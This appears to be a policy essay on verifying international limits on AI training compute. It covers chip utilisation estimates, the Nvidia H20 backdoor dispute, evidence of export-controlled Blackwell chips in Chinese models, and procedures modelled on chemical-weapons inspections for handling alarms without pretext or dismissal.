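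2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Real chips do less, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the maximum they achieve is called *utilisation*. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips performed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit. At 10 per cent they performed about 5.2 × 10²³, half the limit. They reached the limit at just over 19 per cent, so a device that detected only that the chips were busy could not show whether they had exceeded it. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation and the associated power use among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

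The maximum speed is uncertain too. Many AI chips work about twice as fast when they handle numbers with fewer digits. If the operator had used such numbers, the maximum would be 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and even 10 per cent utilisation would put the total slightly over the limit.

An inspector who was sure of the speed and considered every utilisation from 10 to 40 per cent equally likely would put the chance of exceeding the limit at 69 per cent. That might be enough for a body that decides on the balance of probabilities, but not for one that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two technical bodies could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach different conclusions from the same alarm.

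Even a reliable total would not show whether an operator had broken the limit, because the limit applies to a single training run. A hundred researchers running a hundred small experiments could together use 2 × 10²⁴ operations without breaking it, while 5 × 10²³ operations could be one part of a run that the operator had split between several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about such distributed training, which could make even fairly small data centres worth monitoring.

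Other states would have trouble checking the alarm from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-type chips need, but may miss smaller ones. By the same ratio, a data centre with 2,000 of these chips would use about 2 megawatts, so satellites might miss it.

The operator might still have broken the rules by failing to declare the work. That would be a procedural breach, like Iraq's failure to cooperate fully under Resolution 1441, and inspectors could establish it without knowing how heavily the chips were used. A government could easily exaggerate such a breach by truthfully saying that a rival had secretly used 2,000 chips and letting its audience infer that the rival had trained a forbidden model.

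### China's questions about the H20

Governments already argue about what AI chips can reveal. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the most advanced AI chips, over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China. A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device. According to TRT World, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to report their location, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

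The lawmakers' proposals are weak evidence that the H20 had tracking. They show that some Americans wanted tracking in exported chips, but there would have been less reason to demand it if the H20 already had it. The experts' statements could have been much stronger evidence, but the regulator did not say who the experts were or what they based their claims on.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that chips should not have such features. The post, published in English and Chinese, urged American policymakers to drop their tracking proposals, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in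 GPUs*).

Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to deny the charge, and outsiders could not easily check the denial. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem. China was in effect asking Nvidia to prove that something did not exist, as the Security Council had asked Iraq to do.

The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Beijing may have wanted to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip, but a sincerely worried regulator would also have raised its concerns then. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator does not appear to have published any evidence or ruling since.

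Nvidia has begun to track some of its chips openly. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, to help combat smuggling (Martin 2026, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best. An error of that size can put a chip in the wrong country, for instance on the wrong side of the narrow strait between Singapore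 and Malaysia.

This does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because software that customers know they are running is not a hidden function in the hardware. But a Chinese official who doubted the denial in 2025 is unlikely to be reassured.

### Export-controlled chips in Chinese models

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using them. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a Blackwell type, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan (2026), in *White House*). He also accused it of copying the abilities of an American model to build its model Kimi K3. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

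Officials had published no technical evidence about the chips. In November, the researcher Will DePue presented some in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that start out random and change during training. The starting values depend partly on the chip that generated them, and traces of them survive in the finished model. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting settings and chip layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. Kimi K3 matched a layout with 152 processor cores, which points to the GB200 or GB300. Five other Chinese models also matched Blackwell chips.

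The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. In a search that large, the strongest match produced by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above random variation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Because the weights are public, other researchers can repeat the analysis.

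DePue's result supports what Kratsios said about the type of chip. DePue acknowledges that it does not show whether the chips were in Thailand, how Moonshot got access to them, or whether anyone broke American law. The result identifies only the type of chip that generated the starting values, so the claim that the same type did the training is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Utilisation matters here too. DePue estimated that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 chips, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and a run of two to three months. The same arithmetic gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for an older model, DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had disclosed 2,048, so the method can work well. But his full range for Kimi K3 was much wider, from 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

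Two days before DePue published, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that described Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had an American export licence.

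If these documents are genuine, they show that Moonshot had access to banned chips inside China. They do not confirm what Kratsios had said or show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, because they date the rental to August, after the model's release, and the B300 has 148 cores, not 152.

The wider claim that restricted chips reach China is now hard to deny. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth $3.2 billion linked to restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes planned investments as well as finished installations, so it does not measure how many chips arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed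 computers were "being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). He was speaking of smuggling in general, so his statement does not settle the case against Moonshot.

### Would alarms invite pretext?

The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Most governments could not check an alarm for themselves.
2. It would arrive before anyone had investigated it.
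3. It would depend on technology made by a rival of the accused state.
4. The accuser might believe that falling behind in AI would be a disaster.

Sooner or later, on this argument, a government will cite an alarm to justify sanctions, sabotage or an attack that it already wanted.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives some support to the first premise. Fujimoto and Benz write that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can validate, such as the neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They see no equivalent for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. But counting chips and metering power are physical measurements too, so their objection applies less to hardware alarms than to judgements about the models. Governments can also misuse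 evidence that is easy to follow, such as the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Powell cited against Iraq, a figure that came from a simple subtraction.

Speed probably matters less than the second premise suggests. The invasion of Iraq followed months of inspections, and Israel was preparing to attack Iran before the IAEA's Board voted. The number of alarms could be a bigger problem. If an agreement covered 1,000 data centres and each produced one false alarm every five years, there would be 200 a year, or about four a week. A government that had already decided to act would rarely have to wait long for one to cite.

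An alarm that depends on a rival's technology could be less useful as a pretext. If American chips signaled a Chinese violation, neutral governments might wonder whether someone in the United States had tampered with the chips. States already have reason to suspect monitoring equipment that a rival built, because American operatives used UNSCOM's camera relays to spy.

The fourth premise is plausible. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. A government that adopted this policy would look for signs of such a bid, and an alarm about undeclared training would be an obvious one to cite.

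Together, the premises make it likely that some government would cite an alarm in bad faith. They do not show that alarms would cause attacks, because a pretext is by definition not the real reason for an attack. The more lasting damage could be to the monitoring itself, if accused states shut inspectors out, as Iran did in 2025.

### Would alarms invite dismissal?

The opposite worry is that governments would ignore alarms, for three reasons:

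1. Part of the evidence would be secret.
2. The accused state could blame almost any alarm on a fault or a mistake.
3. The states most able to break the agreement would also be the hardest to punish.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because companies will not publish their code and governments will not reveal their spies. Kratsios's accusation gave other governments almost nothing to check. DePue could offer better evidence because Moonshot had released its model, but a state that trained a model in secret probably would not publish the weights.

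The second premise is true of a single alarm but less true of several. If a power meter and a network tap each give a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, and their faults are unrelated, both will give one in the same month only about once in 10,000 months. A shared cause of false alarms, such as a mistake in the declaration, would remove most of that advantage. Better devices would do little to persuade a government that has already made up its mind, as Russia seemed to have done over Khan Shaykhun.

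Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. Powerful violators sometimes give way, as the Soviet Union did over its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. But that took more than six years, and a large training run can finish in three months.

If an AI hardware alarm gave only a weak signal, the accuser could present it as proof and the accused could present its weakness as proof of innocence, as in the dispute over Lop Nur.

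### What a signature can prove

Signed records partly address both arguments. Syrian intelligence officers could threaten a witness from Douma until he changed his story, but threats have no effect on a log. Mathematicians from rival countries who check the same signature will get the same result. Evidence of this kind would have removed some of the doubt in earlier cases such as Khan Shaykhun, where one complaint was that unidentified people had collected the bomb fragments.

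This advantage covers the path from the device to the inspector. A valid signature shows that the record came from something that held the secret key, and that nobody has altered it since. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could also forge records. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of monitoring built into chips.

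A valid signature shows that a reading has not been changed since it was signed, but the reading can still be wrong if the meter is faulty. Similarly, if an officer at Shayrat airbase had digitally signed each logbook entry for the day of the Khan Shaykhun attack, inspectors would know that nobody had changed the entries later, but not whether the entries were true.

Signed records could still help with some findings. If the 2,000 chips had counted their own operations accurately, inspectors would not need to guess the utilisation. A log of the code could help show whether the chips had been used for one model or a hundred. For attribution, the key would identify a chip but not the person who gave it the work. States would still have to judge whether the agreement had been broken and decide what to do about it, because cryptography cannot settle either question.

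## Procedures that limit both pretext and dismissal

Even with a signed log, states still have to agree on who should investigate an alarm, how long the accused state has to explain itself, and what other states may do in the meantime. Technical proposals often leave these questions out. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, distinguish an agreement's rules and institutions from its technical mechanisms and study only the mechanisms. Past disputes suggest seven procedures that could help. None of them can restrain a government determined to attack or to ignore an alarm, but they can make what it is doing more obvious.

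### Separate bodies for separate questions

At the OPCW, inspectors establish facts and member states judge compliance. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked at the organisation for 13 years, describes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) how inspectors translate a legal question into technical questions that measurements can answer. Each answer should bear directly on the legal question and come from accepted methods with known margins of error. For AI chips, "Did this state break the agreement?" might become "How many operations did these chips perform in June, and did they all go into one model?"

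Keeping the two jobs apart makes exaggeration easier to spot. When Powell presented a discrepancy in Iraq's records as evidence of a stockpile, anyone could compare his speech with UNMOVIC's report. Giving attribution to a third body also protects the finding from disputes over blame, as it did at Douma. Trapp writes that the OPCW's Executive Council began to lose its unity after the Security Council created an inquiry to identify who was responsible.

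The main drawback is delay. Almost four years passed between the two reports on Douma. Each body also needs a clear mandate, which the Fact-Finding Mission never had. The Director-General set it up with Syria's consent, and the member states did not negotiate its terms of reference. Trapp thinks this left it open to charges of bias, because it depended on what Syria and later Russia would support. An AI agreement could define all three mandates before anyone is suspected of a violation.

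The most complete AI proposal only partly separates verification from judgments of compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A technical body would coordinate verification, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would judge compliance. Both countries would have to agree to remove the technical body's director, who would therefore be better protected than José Bustani was at the OPCW. But either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not exempt findings, so either could try to veto evidence against itself.

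### Fixed words for levels of confidence

An agreement could define a few terms and require the technical body to use them. "Possible" might mean a probability of 20 to 50 per cent, "probable" 50 to 95 per cent, and "established" anything higher. If the body reported that monitors had detected nothing, it would also have to state the smallest violation they would probably have caught.

Such a rule would have exposed the panel's overstatement about the crater at Khan Shaykhun and made it harder for China to present the CTBTO's first statement on Lop Nur as proof of innocence.

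Fixed wording mainly helps against pretext. To help against dismissal, states would also have to agree in advance what action each term justifies. If they agree that "probable" justifies an inspection, a government cannot later refuse one because the evidence falls short of certainty. Exact percentages would give a false impression of precision. Nobody has a long series of similar cases from which to calculate the probability that a particular helicopter was Syrian, so a figure of 70 per cent would be a judgement, and governments would argue that it should have been 45. Broad probability bands would leave less to argue about, although governments would still dispute cases near the boundaries.

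### Data that several states can analyse

Outside experts could check the Lop Nur signal, which came from a shared network, but not most of the American evidence on the 1979 flash. Monitoring devices in data centres could similarly send signed records to several governments at once.

Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and that each run its own verification with help from its intelligence agencies. Neither would have to trust the other's analysis. But in the most dangerous cases, one of them would be accusing the other, and no one else would have the data to settle the dispute.

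Laboratories in other countries could do that. The technical body could test them in much the same way the OPCW tests its outside laboratories. It would run a known job on a test cluster and mix the recordings with real ones, and it would drop any laboratory that misread the test recordings.

Sharing data conflicts with secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even harmless-looking records can reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the records until better AI can extract more from them. States that fear this will share less. The resulting gaps give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear worse. Daley hopes to slow this cycle by letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but he doubts anyone can stop it completely.

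Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could be limited to a yes-or-no answer, which is one bit. Copying a large model could take terabytes, so inspectors could ask for much fuller answers without being able to steal the model. But even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm.

Another compromise would be to leave the full records at the data centre and give each government a *hash* of each record, a short number that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. In a dispute, the operator would have to open the records to the laboratories, which could use the hashes to check that no one had altered the records.

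### Dissents published with replies

A rule could allow any analyst who worked on a case to attach a dissent, require managers to answer it within 30 days, and give governments both the dissent and the reply. This could spare dissenters the long wait that Henderson had over Douma.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives governments a similar right to have their views circulated. It lets a member request a *challenge inspection* at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. Afterwards the Director-General must circulate the inspectors' report, and then the assessments of the accusing and accused governments. The article doesn't give this right to an inspector who disagrees with the report.

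Publishing a dissent with a reply would make it harder for governments to dismiss findings by claiming, as they commonly do, that managers had buried the truth. It would also make pretexts harder to construct, because the public would learn which experts disagreed. The published American estimate on Iraq did not include this information.

Governments could press experts who are their citizens to dissent, and newspapers might give one weak objection as much space as the view of twenty experts who agree. The technical body could reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to identify the step in the reasoning they reject and to state which evidence they have seen. Some dissents would contain company secrets, and managers would be tempted to cut more than the secrets, so someone outside the management should approve the cuts.

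### Time to explain in private

Iran had almost no time to respond in June 2025, and complained that the IAEA had never asked it about some of the conclusions. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have ten days to answer another member's request for clarification. If the answer is inadequate, the Executive Council can have experts examine the evidence. After 60 days, the member that made the request may ask for a special session of all members.

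Scher and colleagues shorten the ten days to five, and require an acknowledgement within 36 hours, because AI work moves quickly. They hope the process will be fast enough that governments wait for a ruling before acting themselves.

A company can admit an honest mistake more easily if the exchange is private. If it had left a building off its declaration, it could correct the form before a foreign minister accused it of cheating. Fewer false alarms would reach governments looking for a pretext, and the accused state could not later claim that nobody had asked for its side. The privacy would end as soon as someone leaked the accusation.

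A violator could also use the delay to wipe logs or finish a training run. Five days would matter little in a three-month run, but 60 days would cover two-thirds of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, the suspect could have to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. They warn that this could be expensive, though it need not be for a small site. At the two dollars per chip-hour that they use elsewhere, idling 2,000 chips would cost $96,000 a day, or $480,000 for five days, plus the delay to the work. Other members could compensate an innocent operator. Pausing a million chips would cost $48 million a day, so investigating a whole country carefully would still conflict with the need to finish quickly.

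### A response ladder

An agreed ladder would answer Iklé's question about what to do after detection. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity:

1. Ask for clarification.
2. Investigate the suspect site more closely, for example by interviewing more employees and rechecking more of the training.
3. Use more intrusive methods, such as tests that give fuller answers or, if necessary, letting inspectors read the code.
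4. Pause the chips.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability.

Questions, closer investigation and intrusive tests all produce more evidence, so a weak alarm should either become stronger or fade. The partial penalties are meant instead to deter a state from splitting one large violation into many doubtful ones. They are hard to justify for a single alarm, because if a certain kind of evidence is right 30 per cent of the time, seven in ten of the states punished because of it will be innocent.

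States are more likely to respond to a violation if they agree on a ladder of responses before anyone is accused, because they don't have to start negotiating after the violation. A pretext also becomes easier to recognise, because a government that goes straight from an unexplained power reading to an air strike has skipped the steps it agreed to. The disadvantage is that a violator can look up the penalty for each offence and decide that the violation is worth it.

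The OPCW did something similar in 2011. Russia and the United States were going to miss the final April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. After more than a year of negotiation, the members agreed that the Council would meet as soon as the deadline passed, and that the two countries would set timetables and accept regular reviews. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice. Trapp counts the decision as a success, but it dealt with a delay that both countries admitted, which is much easier to handle than a disputed accusation.

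The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for escalating responses to violations, up to war. The Council could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes. The draft forbids using these as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The attacker would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

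Of these proposals, this one has the most direct safeguards against pretext. The published statement would be useful because it would have required Israel to explain in 2025 how striking missile bases served a nuclear purpose. The other safeguards are weaker. Sanctions and appeals to the Security Council are supposed to come first, except in emergencies, but the attacker decides whether there is one. The Council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack. Scher and colleagues also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. In both cases, the attackers used a report or a vote to support a decision they had largely made already.

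### Investigations that no state has to request

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a proposal from Uppsala University, suggests continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection. The paper argues that states do not request challenge inspections "when a violator has a great-power patron", so verification cannot depend on someone being willing to accuse.

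Syria, which Russia protected, fits this explanation. Sometimes the suspect is itself a great power. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that no official OPCW investigation followed.

But patronage cannot be the whole reason. By 2021, almost 25 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection of another. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. A patron also could not have blocked an inspection alone, because stopping one takes three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risk and worried that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure. In 2013 the Council made it even easier to inspect Syria by giving up its power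 to stop a visit to a site that a member had named, but nobody used that procedure either.

This reluctance is a better reason for automatic triggers than the argument about patrons, because it suggests that governments avoid accusing each other even when the rules favour them. Some governments still use force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

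The OPCW has a partial substitute for automatic triggers. Its Director-General can open an investigation into serious allegations, and a team can leave within 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). But the Director-General has to choose whom to investigate, and members can punish the director for that choice.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, model their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but reverse its voting rule, so that a visit needs the consent of every Council member. China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. If the Council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both sides.

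Their limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would also be hard to combine with automatic triggers. If each data centre had one false alarm every five years, a country with 100 data centres would use up the limit on false alarms alone. Someone would have to decide how large an anomaly must be to justify a visit, which is partly a political judgement. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists.

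States can at least have that argument before anyone is a suspect. An automatic rule makes an alarm harder to dismiss, because there is no hostile accuser to blame, and it prevents governments from choosing a convenient moment for an investigation. They could still cite the alarm as a pretext, so the rule should trigger only an investigation. If it also triggered sanctions, a country could be punished because of a broken meter or readings faked by a hacker.

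### The 2,000-chip alarm, step by step

Suppose an agreement had all seven procedures in place when the alarm came in about 2,000 chips that spent 30 days on undeclared work and may have exceeded 10²⁴ operations.

| Step | Who decides | What suspicious governments could contest | What the operator's government could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm opens a case | Nobody; the agreement fixes the threshold | Whether the monitors missed other chips | Whether the device was faulty or hacked |
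| Private explanation, five days | The technical body judges the answer | Whether the operator is hiding evidence | Whether five days are enough |
| Closer investigation | The technical body's director | Whether inspectors saw enough | Whether they are collecting secrets |
| Finding | The technical body, after several laboratories report | Whether the wording is too weak | Whether the wording is too strong |
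| Attribution | A separate team | Whether the government ordered the work | Whether it should have known about the work |
| Compliance judgement | Other member states, by vote | Whether voters are protecting an ally | Whether voters are hostile |
| Response | The same states, using the agreed ladder | Whether it is too mild | Whether it is too harsh |

The operator might admit that the work was undeclared but say that many researchers shared the chips for small experiments. Inspectors would then examine the logs and rerun parts of the work. If the laboratories concluded that the chips achieved 17 to 25 per cent of their maximum speed, for a total of 0.9 to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, most of them on one model, the finding might read: "It is established that the work was undeclared. It is probable that one training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations."

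One laboratory dissents. It estimates that the run used 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but a fifth of these repeated work lost in crashes. Without them the total is about 0.9 × 10²⁴, below the limit. The technical body accepts the arithmetic and replies that the agreement does not specify whether repeated work counts. Further measurement cannot settle what the states agreed to, so that question belongs to the political body.

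A hostile government could still claim that inspectors had caught a rival building a forbidden model, and the rival could still claim it had done nothing wrong, but both would be contradicting a two-sentence finding that anyone could read.

The vote is the step most likely to fail. If the operator were Chinese, most governments would have reasons unrelated to chips to please or offend Beijing. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, China would also have to agree to the judgement against it.

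Their draft would, however, make a breach easier to prove. Training runs of more than 10²² operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Even at a tenth of their maximum speed, 2,000 chips would pass that threshold in about 14 hours, so a dispute would be more about whether the operator had permission than how heavily it had used the chips. But the draft also assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. On a strict reading, an operator that ran an unapproved job overnight would be guilty of the gravest offence in the agreement, and other states could claim grounds for an attack.

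Even a fair and quick procedure might come too late. Daley points out that monitors provide information but no warning if they detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Here the alarm covers 30 days of work already done. If the operator finished the model in that time, switching off the chips would not remove it. Other states would have to find and delete every copy of the model file, which monitoring built into the chips was not designed to do.
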